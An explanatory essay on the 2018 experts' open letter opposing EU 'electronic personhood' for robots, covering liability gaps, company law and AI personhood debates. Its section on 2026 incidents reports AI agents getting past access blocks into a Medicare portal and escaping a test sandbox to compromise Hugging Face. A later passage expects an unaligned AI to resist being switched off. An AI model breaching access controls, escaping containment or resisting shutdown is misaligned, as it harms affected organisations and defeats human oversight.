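# The 2018 experts' open letter against electronic personhood for robots, and what it implies for robot registration

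## What the Parliament proposed and how the experts answered

In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent an open letter to the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. They asked it not to act on a proposal the European Parliament had made fourteen months earlier, that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", themselves liable for the damage they cause. The Parliament had also called for a register of advanced robots, in a separate paragraph of the same text. The immediate dispute was about who pays when a robot injures someone, and it depended on an older legal question about what kinds of things can owe a debt.

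### What a legal person is

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings have this status from birth, and lawyers call them natural persons. Legislators have extended the status, known as legal personality, to certain organisations, the most familiar being the company. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease, borrow money and appear in court in its own name. If a bakery company fails to pay for its flour, the miller sues the company and collects from the company's assets. The shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they put in.

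Companies have this status because it is useful. Suppliers deal with one party instead of several hundred shareholders, the business can outlive its founders, and investors know in advance how much they can lose. Nobody has to believe that a company has a mind, since directors and employees decide and sign on its behalf. The open letter calls a non-human legal person of this kind a "legal entity". A company also has fewer rights than a human being. It can own land but cannot marry or vote.

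Journalists explained electronic personhood by comparing it to the legal personhood of companies. Gizmodo pointed out that since a company shields its owners from many claims, a robot with legal personality might shield its manufacturer.

### The resolution of 16 February 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution and has no legal force. In the EU, the Commission drafts legislation, and Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Parliament only to request a draft. The Commission could decline if it gave reasons, as EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) explained on the day of the vote. Some press coverage overstated the resolution's status, and Gizmodo wrote of "a proposed EU law". Members passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects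 idea of basic universal income* gives the same figures, but the European Parliament's procedural summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

The proposal concerned "smart robots", which Members described as machines that gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with their surroundings, adapt their behaviour, have at least some physical body and are not alive in the biological sense. This description excluded software with no body. The ability to learn was optional.

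The Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence, and described this autonomy as "of a purely technological nature". Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France who later wrote the open letter, had examined the same wording in a study for the Parliament, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016). She approved of "technological" because it excluded consciousness, but advised deleting "influence" because a robot decides by responding to outside stimuli. Members kept "influence". In *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog, a legal scholar doubted that anyone could say when a computer is "taking decisions". On a loose reading, even the Game of Life, a simulation that runs on a handful of fixed rules, takes decisions.

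On liability, paragraph 56 set the position for the time being: "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Paragraph 59 looked further ahead. In it the Parliament asked the Commission, when assessing the impact of any future law, to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible solutions, and listed six:

- (a) compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would take out as car owners do;
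- (b) a compensation fund, meaning money set aside in advance to pay victims whom insurance does not cover;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund or jointly insure the robot;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single payment and regular ones;
- (e) a registration number that links each robot to its fund;
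- (f) a specific legal status for robots "in the long run".

Under option (f), "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could acquire "the status of electronic persons" and would themselves be "responsible for making good any damage" they caused. Members added that electronic personality might apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. The first five options concern money that humans supply and the related records, and only option (f) would make the robot itself owe compensation. Option (c) would already let humans cap what they owe without creating a new legal person.

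### How the text changed between draft and vote

As rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, prepared the text for other members to amend. Her draft of 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), went further than the version that passed.

| Point | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the new status | None given | "In the long run" |
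| What an electronic person would have | "Specific rights and obligations", including the duty to make good damage | Responsibility for making good damage, with no mention of rights |
| Robots that act independently | Electronic personality applies | Electronic personality "possibly" applies |
| Effect of greater autonomy | Less responsibility for other parties | More responsibility for the robot's trainer |
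| Who is responsible at present | No general statement | A human |

In the draft, the compensation fund was "not only" to pay victims but also to handle investments, donations and payments to robots for their services, which comes close to giving a robot a bank account. Members deleted the second half of the sentence but left in the words "not only", so option (b) in the adopted text is grammatically incomplete.

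The draft, too, only asked the Commission to explore options. The amendments weakened the content of the option and removed "rights", the word that mattered most to the later dispute. Before then, in June 2016, a Reuters report in Fortune, *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as 'Electronic Persons' in Europe* (2016), had said that robot workers could become electronic persons and that their owners might have to pay social security for them. Delvaux was unhappy with the amended text, but in the complaint that EU Reporter quoted, she accused a right-wing coalition of refusing to consider the effects of robots on employment and did not mention electronic persons.

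### How the letter came about

Nevejans had opposed the idea well before the vote. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee commissioned her study while it was considering the draft, and she completed the manuscript in October 2016. She urged legislators to "resist calls to establish a legal personality based on science fiction" and titled one section "Incongruity of establishing robots as liable legal persons". She nevertheless wrote that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking where a machine caused damage that nobody could easily trace to human error.

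The Commission's work on its first strategy for AI and robotics prompted the letter. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) warned colleagues that the strategy "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots". She said that she had modelled the letter on one of Elon Musk's and that more than 100 people had already signed. RENFORCE Blog says the letter was written in March 2018, while TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) reports that it is dated 5 April. Its addressees included the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. The letter seems to have reached the general press about a week later. CBS News' *Experts Warn That Robots Should Not Be Given Legal Rights* reported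 that the experts spoke out on a Thursday, when Delvaux had not yet commented. She commented on Friday 13 April.

Besides Nevejans, Gizmodo named two prominent signatories: Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics affiliated with the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. Gizmodo counted 156 experts from 14 countries. Hansens's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* put the number at 162 by 13 April. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gave 220, and RENFORCE Blog counted 257 on 8 June. The number grew because the letter stayed open for signature on its own website. These counts show how far Nevejans's call had spread, but not what share of robotics or law specialists agreed with her.

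The signatories also had different reasons for signing. Sanja Dogramadzi, who works on medical robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, told TechSPARK that the creators of AI are "solely responsible for its actions" and that she wanted governing principles for AI instead of a legal status. The RENFORCE Blog author signed after a seminar in Utrecht on 28 May, concluding that the Parliament should have drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously and after more thorough study of robotics, a milder complaint than the letter's own. Organisations could sign too, and the Greek group Homo Digitalis signed through its president, Elpida Vamvaka.

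In the version of the short letter that UP' Magazine printed, the signatories began by supporting European rules for robotics and AI, then quoted paragraph 59(f). They asked the EU to weigh the technology's economic, legal, societal and ethical effects without haste or bias, for the benefit of all humanity. They then rejected the electronic person on two grounds. The technical ground was that its supporters overrated robots and wrongly thought liability impossible to prove. The legal and ethical ground was that no existing model would fit, whether the natural person, the legal entity or the trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quoted their description of the proposed status as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The signatories closed by asking the EU to encourage the robotics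 and AI industry while putting the protection of users and third parties at the centre of its rules, and to create a workable legal framework for innovative and reliable machines. They made no demand concerning the register.

### Delvaux's reply

According to Hansens, Delvaux answered in a press release that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study what a legal status would imply. She thought the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her all the more because some of them had contributed to the work that led up to it, as Nevejans had. She added that she had preferred a risk-based approach, in which liability falls on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* likewise records that she wanted to start a discussion about liability and did not claim that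 electronic personhood was the best answer.

She was largely right about the wording. The signatories introduced paragraph 59(f) as the Parliament's "recommendation" and left out the opening words of paragraph 59, which make it one of several possibilities for study. They also did not quote paragraph 56, where the Parliament had placed present responsibility on humans. Her account of her own preference fits the record less well. Paragraph 53, which she cited, leaves the Commission to choose between the risk-based approach and strict liability, which requires proof of damage and its cause but not of fault. Her 2016 draft had favoured strict liability "as a rule" and had also offered robots "specific rights".

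Nevejans told reporters that legal personality would blur the relation between human and machine, so that legislators "could progressively move towards the attribution of rights to the robot" (quoted by CBS News). This concern gave the signatories a reason to object while electronic personhood was still only a subject for study, before the Commission had put it into a strategy.

### The Commission's strategy of 25 April 2018

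The Commission's AI strategy, published on 25 April, did not propose creating electronic persons. The signatories wanted this outcome, but the timing is weak evidence that they caused it. Their letter was dated less than three weeks before the strategy, and the Commission had been working on the strategy since at least March.

The Commission also had its own reasons to leave the idea alone. In the plenary debate of February 2017, a speaker who appears to have represented the Commission told members that existing EU legislation, such as the rules on machinery and product safety, already applied to robots, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Commission's formal response to the resolution, which the legislative database Parltrack lists under a 2017 number, also came before the letter. The Parliament itself had put electronic persons off to "the long run",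 and its rapporteur was now saying in public that she preferred another solution. At the Utrecht seminar in May, the law scholar Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality, since an entirely new civil law regime would be difficult to base on the treaty article that governs the internal market. To show that the letter caused the omission, one would need an earlier draft of the strategy that included electronic persons, or the word of an official who took them out.

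## Whether autonomous robots leave victims without anyone to sue

Members of the European Parliament listed electronic personhood among their options because they expected liability gaps, in which a robot causes harm and existing rules make nobody responsible for compensating the victim. The signatories of the open letter rejected this reasoning, and Nevejans added that an electronic person would make matters worse because manufacturers could leave it to pay the compensation.

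### The Parliament's argument

The European Parliament gave its reasons in the recitals, the lettered paragraphs that precede the requests in a resolution. They amount to four steps:

1. Robots that adapt and learn show "a certain degree of unpredictability", because each one learns from its own experience (recital AI).
2. Fault-based rules reach a human only if the victim can trace the robot's act to that person, who must also have been able to foresee and avoid it (recital AD).
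3. Product liability, which makes a producer pay for damage caused by a defective product, requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them (recital AH).
4. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool in somebody's hands (recital AB). Where it decides for itself, the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible" (recital AF).

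Suppose a care robot learns over several months that nursing home residents step aside for it, and then knocks over a resident who doesn't. Nobody taught it to do this, the staff followed the manual, and the robot left the factory in working order. If the resident breaks a hip and sues, the claim against the home might fail because the home was not at fault, and the claim against the producer might fail because the robot was not defective.

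The last step does not follow from the others. In recital AD, Members also acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on what anyone could foresee. Under German law, for example, a car's keeper ordinarily pays for injuries even if nobody drove carelessly. In recital AE, Members accepted that product liability and the rules on users' harmful conduct apply to robots. Recital AH also wrongly confined the 1985 Product Liability Directive to "manufacturing defects". Under that directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so bad design and poor warnings also count. Nevejans read it this broadly and thought it could cover a producer who had told customers too little about a robot's dangers.

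Members were nevertheless responding to a real problem. Under the 1985 directive, a producer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, or that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. Both defences help the maker of a machine that changes as it learns. Lawyers also disagreed about whether software on its own was a "product". In 2017, therefore, some victims of learning robots might well have been left without compensation. That was a reason to extend strict liability, but creating a new kind of legal person was only one possible way to do so.

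### The letter's two denials

The signatories disputed the first step on technical grounds. In the passage The Irish Times quoted, they accused the proposal's supporters of "a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning capacities". A manufacturer can know the risk of accidents without being able to predict a particular one. The maker of the care robot cannot say which resident it will knock over, but can estimate how many falls a thousand such robots will cause in a year, and an insurer can set a premium on that basis.

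According to Hansens, the experts objected on legal grounds to the conclusion that robot liability would be impossible to prove, calling it an error. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, reported a bolder claim, that the EU's existing civil law rules were sufficient. Delvaux disagreed with this second claim, telling Delcker that she was "more and more convinced" that current legislation could not cope with self-learning machines.

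The signatories denied both that robots are as capable as claimed and that victims would have no one to sue, but they needed only the second denial. If the law can make someone pay for damage caused by even an unpredictable robot, it does not matter whether the signatories were right about what robots can do.

### Who would pay

Nevejans had already worked through the possible defendants in section 3.2 of her 2016 study. Where a victim cannot use the 1985 directive, she proposed looking to one of the following:

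- **Producer or designer.** They pay for damage that comes from the robot's design or production, such as an error in an algorithm. A buyer would sue in contract, while an injured bystander would use the rules for people who have no contract.
- **Programmer.** Many robots come with open-source software, and buyers write their own applications for it. Whoever wrote the application that led to the damage pays.
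- **User or owner.** They pay for damage the robot does in use or while it is still learning. If the victim is an employee using the robot at work, the rules on workplace accidents apply.
- **Lessor.** A demonstration robot may pass through a series of shops, each of which teaches it something. If nobody can tell which shop taught it the harmful habit, the firm that hires it out pays, unless there is evidence pointing elsewhere.

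The rule for lessors deals directly with the Parliament's difficulty by naming a party who pays if no one can determine what the robot learned and where. Legislators could write the same kind of default for the nursing home.

Nevejans conceded that self-learning might make it harder to find out what caused the damage. Even under strict liability, the victim would have to prove the damage and the causal link, and she thought it would "remain tricky" to decide who should ultimately bear the cost. She also warned against a special regime for autonomous robots, because the parties would need an expert in every case to establish whether the robot was autonomous enough to qualify.

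Later work for the Commission supports the concession. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, and concluded that legislators should ease the burden of proof on victims. Proof can be so difficult or expensive that a victim gives up, even though someone is liable. The signatories were right that liability was not impossible to prove, but the claim that existing rules were sufficient was too optimistic.

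### Whether personhood would shield manufacturers

The letter's supporters also argued that personhood would shield manufacturers. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Nevejans told Delcker. Sharkey called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, replied that robots should have some sort of legal personality "like companies have". She expected the present model, in which the manufacturer, the owner or both are liable, to become unworkable once robots were fully autonomous. Supporters of personhood imagined a compulsory insurance scheme that the robot would pay into from its own earnings.

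Her comparison does not answer the charge, because companies exist partly to limit what the people behind them can lose. But Nevejans overstated the matter too. A haulage company's liability for a crash does not release the firm that sold it faulty brakes, and paragraph 59(f) did not state that an electronic person's liability would replace the producer's. Whether manufacturers escape liability depends on whether legislators let victims sue them as well as the electronic person.

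Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, pointed out in *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, August 2018) that drivers largely control ordinary cars, whereas one manufacturer's algorithm runs a whole fleet of autonomous ones. The manufacturer is therefore the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent accidents at the lowest cost, and may be the only party able to prevent them at all. If it must pay damages, it has a reason to spend money on safety. A separate robot entity that paid in its place would remove that reason and leave victims with the loss.

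Supporters of electronic persons proposed to solve this with a fund. Wagner thought compulsory insurance would be more efficient, but noted that manufacturers and users would still not be liable for any claim above the insured sum. There may be arguments for such a cap, but he wanted legislators to discuss it openly and, if they approved, impose it directly instead of hiding it in a new legal status.

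Wagner made one exception, for robots that a user builds from hardware and software by different makers, or whose safety features the user alters. It would be unfair to make the victim take the machine apart to discover whose component had failed. The victim could instead sue a single defendant, an electronic person with liability insurance. The insurer would pay the victim and then seek reimbursement from the hardware maker, the programmer or the user. Wagner advised legislators to concentrate on product liability until robots of this kind became common.

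He also saw a weakness in product liability. To decide whether an algorithm is defective under the 1985 directive, a court must weigh the cost of precautions against the likely harm, much as it would in judging negligence, even though lawyers call the directive strict. Comparing the algorithm with a human driver is misleading because the two have different accidents. If courts compare it with the best algorithm on the market, every other manufacturer will bear the full cost of its accidents, which is hard to reconcile with fair competition.

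### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot is legally an electronic person and has a fund of 200,000 euros, which its producer paid in. A defect in its navigation software makes it hit a cyclist, who suffers losses of 1 million euros.

| | Robot's fund pays | Producer pays in addition | Cyclist recovers | Cyclist bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse to the producer | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 | €800,000 |
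| Recourse to the producer | €200,000 | €800,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 |

The second row applies only if the cyclist can prove the defect and the producer is solvent. If a software fix costing 300,000 euros would have prevented the accident, a producer who can lose only the fund saves money by leaving the defect unfixed, while a producer who must pay the full damages saves 700,000 euros by fixing it.

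A cyclist who cannot prove the defect would get 200,000 euros from the robot's fund instead of nothing. But a compensation fund or compulsory insurance could pay the same sum without making the robot a person.

In 2017, critics of the Parliament's idea described two ways it could be abused. In the first, people try to avoid liability by giving the robot the activities most likely to end in a lawsuit. Courts can sometimes look behind a legal entity to the people who profit from it, but they seldom do. When the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that traded in tin, collapsed in the 1980s, its creditors sued the member states, and the British House of Lords rejected their claims. In the second kind of abuse, the robot itself infringes people's rights and nobody directs it any longer, so a court that looked behind it would find no controller. The robot may have no money left,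 and a judge cannot send it to prison. But if whoever built the robot and whoever set it to work remain liable by law, the victim still has someone to sue.

Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, reprinted the abstract of a November 2026 paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca starts from the fact that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner can therefore shield assets by dividing one business among many entities with little money in each. In the invented case, a company that runs ten robots and holds 2 million euros can pay the injured cyclist in full. If the owner turns the robots into ten electronic persons with 200,000 euros each, the total is unchanged, but the cyclist receives only a fifth of the compensation.

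Pooling the money again would not be enough, because many entities may run on the same model. If a single defect caused ten such accidents in a week, the victims would have claims of 10 million euros against a pool of 2 million. Zucca concludes that the decisive incentive has to fall on the model's developer, who bears only a small fraction of the harm under current rules. The developer would have to bear nearly all the loss that the businesses using the model cannot pay. Zucca contrasts this with securitisation, in which lenders sell packaged loans to investors and must keep at least 5% of the risk.

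Zucca also doubts capital rules borrowed from insurance, such as one that requires enough money to stay solvent with 99.5% probability. A rare failure that hits every entity at once can fall in the remaining 0.5%, and then the rule gives entities almost no incentive to prevent it. Zucca still thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if courts added together the liability of entities under common control, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held capital to pay.

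### What EU institutions did from 2019

In November 2019, the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reported that national law gave victims at least basic protection, but that complex, opaque and self-learning systems could leave some victims without compensation they deserved. The group saw no need to give autonomous systems legal personality for liability purposes. It reasoned that existing persons are generally responsible for the risks behind the harm, and that where they are not, it is better to impose new duties on them than to create a new kind of legal person. An electronic person would also need assets, and compensation would be limited to what those assets could cover. The group recommended strict liability for those who operate risky technology in public places, and a duty to keep records, with the burden of proof shifting if the records were missing.

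In October 2020 the Parliament dropped its own suggestion. Its resolution on civil liability for AI stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and that the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Members proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, with compensation capped at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage. The injured cyclist would have recovered everything from the operator, provided the robot counted as high-risk. The caps are hard to reconcile with a principle in Delvaux's 2016 draft that Nevejans had fully supported: victims should not receive less merely because a robot caused the damage.

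The Commission proposed two directives in September 2022. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had led to the AI's harmful output. Wagner (2022) questioned whether a second directive was needed at that stage of the technology. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs claims based on a user's carelessness.

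The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which is due to apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive answers the Parliament's 2017 complaints closely:

- Software is a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine.
- A court that assesses a defect must consider how the product's ability to go on learning affects its safety.
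- A manufacturer cannot plead that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control.
- Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive still has gaps. Only human beings can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Producers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. A victim of Wagner's home-built robot can sue the maker of a defective component, but must first identify the component. The letter's signatories got the result they wanted on legal personality, but through substantial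 new legislation that would have been unnecessary if existing law had been sufficient.

### The Medicare breach of 2026

The claim that supporters of electronic persons overvalued robots now looks weaker. According to AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*, an OpenAI agent, a program that acts on its own, was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June 2026. It reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July and says that the portal held aggregate data on health spending. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed another intrusion. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, an agent broke out of a closed test environment, gained internet access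 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Both agents acted in ways their makers had not planned, as recital AI had predicted. They had no bodies, however, so they fell outside the Parliament's definition of a smart robot. Machines with bodies have advanced more slowly. The insurer ERGO (2026) reports that humanoid robots have started carrying and sorting boxes in the first logistics centres. The signatories may have judged the robots of 2018 correctly, but the Parliament had asked about "the long run", and software that fit the recital's prediction appeared about nine years later.

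The Australian government still had a company to hold to account after an autonomous OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had been slow to disclose it. His government also ordered a forensic investigation, according to *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026). In August, a group of US states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion, demanding its records of that incident and of any earlier unauthorised access by its models (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

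Neither a rebuke nor an investigation gives victims damages, and a leak of aggregate statistics may cause little loss that a court could measure. The law firm Mallesons advises that Australian organisations will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do. Another firm, Astris Law, says that whenever a court has had to decide who is responsible for an automated system, it has chosen the business that deployed it, though the firm calls the harder cases untested. In *Quoine*, a Singapore dispute over trading software, the judges considered what the programmer had known, which is of little help if no human set the parameters behind the harmful act. Criminal liability is even harder to establish, because offences of unauthorised access usually require intent, and perhaps no human at OpenAI intended this access.

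OpenAI was also easy to identify as a defendant because it was a large company that knew the agent was its own and eventually said so. If an anonymous user had run the agent on a rented server, the Australian government might have had a good claim without knowing whom to sue. Making the agent a legal person would not have revealed who was running it, and the agent could have paid damages only if someone had already given it money.

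## Whether a robot could fit any existing form of legal personality

The signatories' other main argument would stand even if electronic persons had enough money to compensate every victim. They argued by elimination that no legal status suits a robot:

1. A robot's status would have to derive from the natural person, the legal entity or the trust.
2. The natural person model fails because the robot would then hold human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship. This would contradict the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and the European Convention on Human Rights.
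3. The legal entity model fails because a legal entity has humans behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
4. The trust model fails because it still needs a human trustee and would not settle who is liable.
5. No legal status for robots is therefore appropriate.

The letter covers each model in only a few lines. Nevejans gave fuller reasons in section 3.1 of her 2016 study, where she called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

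### Human rights for robots

In the study, Nevejans asked which rights a robot would get, and suggested life (nobody may destroy it), dignity, equality with humans, retirement and pay. She imagined a farm robot demanding leave, and a care robot demanding a salary before it would look after an elderly patient. Nobody would buy such machines, so rights for robots could destroy the market for them. She also feared that humans would be reduced to the status of machines.

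She was criticising Delvaux's draft, which included "specific rights" for robots. Members later deleted those rights, so the objection counts against the adopted text only if a legislator who gives a robot one legal capacity must give it all the others.

Existing law does not give every legal person the same rights. The First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", so companies hold a Convention right without having a right to life. The EU Charter lets companies petition the European Parliament. In *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), a reply to the letter, the Turin law professor Ugo Pagallo pointed out that companies' rights also vary by country. American companies enjoy freedom of speech, while most companies in the EU have no political rights.

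Pagallo also mentioned the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in March 2017, a month after the Parliament's vote. The river can own property and sue, but it cannot vote or marry. Two human guardians act for it, one chosen by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

Some scholars now recommend splitting legal personality into separate rights and duties. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and can split up. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting future human-level AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. They expect such systems to have goals that conflict with human ones, and think that an AI system with something to lose would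 have reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. Neither proposal requires giving a robot dignity or citizenship. The signatories were right that giving a robot the full set of human rights would be hard to reconcile with the Charter, but the Parliament had not proposed doing so.

### Whether a machine could deserve personhood

A legislator might also recognise a robot as a natural person because of what it is, whether or not this is useful. Alexander and Simon (2026) explain in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that states create companies and may dissolve them, but recognise natural persons rather than create them, and cannot revoke their fundamental rights.

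Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that no current AI system qualifies for natural personhood. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Such personhood, they say, requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strongly felt good and bad experiences. They do not rule out artificial consciousness, but think the architecture of today's neural networks makes it unlikely. Even if today's systems were conscious, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, because leading systems increasingly operate as swarms, with no single lasting subject to hold the rights. AI systems are also easy to copy, and Hoel (2026) adds in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters.

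Alexander and Simon agree that current systems fall short of personhood. They would expect an AI person to meet most of six criteria: reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity, sentience or consciousness, a firm inclination to act morally, and the ability to keep promises. They think some robots might meet the identity criterion better than a chatbot does. A language model runs as billions of brief, overlapping instances on many servers. A robot that keeps its memory and does all its thinking in its own body, with no backup, is much easier to identify as a single entity. The objection about swarms and copies is therefore weaker against the physical robots the Parliament had in mind.

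The two pairs disagree about what would happen if a system did qualify. Hoel argues that giving AI rights means losing human control, because rights exist to protect their holders from control. Alexander and Simon answer that the law could still require an off-switch. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, comparable to the human right to life. Deleting the system would infringe this right, but switching it off would not if its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and current state were stored, because it could later resume where it stopped. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, and states already restrict human liberty through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment, provided they follow a fair procedure.

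If Alexander and Simon are right, the signatories were too quick to infer a contradiction from a conflict of rights. Courts regularly weigh rights against each other, as the European Court of Human Rights did with a celebrity's privacy and press freedom in *Von Hannover v. Germany*. But the comparison with quarantine depends on the suspension ending. If a system never passes its safety review and so stays off, its right to exist is worth very little. They also doubt that a system nobody can align with human values would qualify as a person. It would then have no right against being switched off, though they expect it to resist.

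The Parliament's electronic person would not have raised this problem, because legislators would have created it by statute, as they create companies, and could have abolished it the same way. The comparison with companies is therefore more important.

### Whether a human has to stand behind the robot

Nevejans began with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who traced the word "person" to the Latin for a mask. On this view, a company is a mask through which human beings act, and without them it is "a mere empty shell". She argued that if a human represents the robot, the electronic person is only a legal fiction, and creating it would be an elaborate way to achieve "such a pointless result". If no human represents it, the machine itself becomes a legal actor, and she could not see how "a carcass devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will" could do that.

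She was wrong to call a status with a human representative pointless, because it would shift losses from one party to another. EU law has provided for single-member companies since 1989. A baker who owns and runs such a company is its only representative, but the company's creditors ordinarily cannot take the baker's house. An electronic person with a human representative would separate assets in the same way. This might well be harmful, because underfunded entities cannot fully compensate victims.

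The letter's shorter version is also hard to reconcile with its argument on liability. In the liability argument, the signatories maintained that the law could find a human to pay for a robot's damage, while in the shorter version they objected that no human represents or directs the robot. Both claims can be true, since a manufacturer can be liable for a machine it does not direct from moment to moment. But if a human is connected closely enough to the robot to be liable, legislators could also appoint a human to represent it, as New Zealand did for a river.

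Nevejans was more troubled by the possibility that a robot would have no human directing it. In 2016 she was certain that no robot could yet act in law "without a human being pulling its strings". She doubted that this would change within the draft resolution's timeframe of 10 to 15 years.

Ten years later, an AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage on its own. Luna has no body, and the law does not treat it as a person, so someone else must own the goods and owe the wages. Nevejans's forecast about what machines could do now looks wrong, but Luna's abilities do not settle whether the law should let a machine owe wages itself.

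Nevejans also acknowledged that the Parliament had not based electronic personality on consciousness and had only the "simple operational objective" of making robots liable. Companies have legal personality without having feelings, so if the purpose is operational, a robot's lack of an inner life matters less than whether a legal entity can function with no humans in it.

### Companies with no members

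Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, and five colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017). They started from the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves. The scheme has four steps:

1. A human founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
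3. The founder transfers the system, and any money it needs, to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves a company with no members.

The software controls a legal person but is still not one itself. AI systems could therefore "gain some of the incidents of legal personality", in a phrase Pagallo quotes, without any change in the law. If the scheme works, the signatories were wrong to assume that a legal entity always has humans behind it.

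It is doubtful whether a robot could run a company with no human members. American LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern reads some of these provisions as defaults that the operating agreement can override, but a judge might well refuse to let a founder use the agreement to remove the last human from a company. Delaware's statute requires the company to wind up unless a new member joins in time. European law is stricter about managers. A German GmbH, the usual form of private company, must have a human managing director, and a British company needs at least one human director. The signatories' assumption therefore fairly describes much of European company law, though legislators could change that law.

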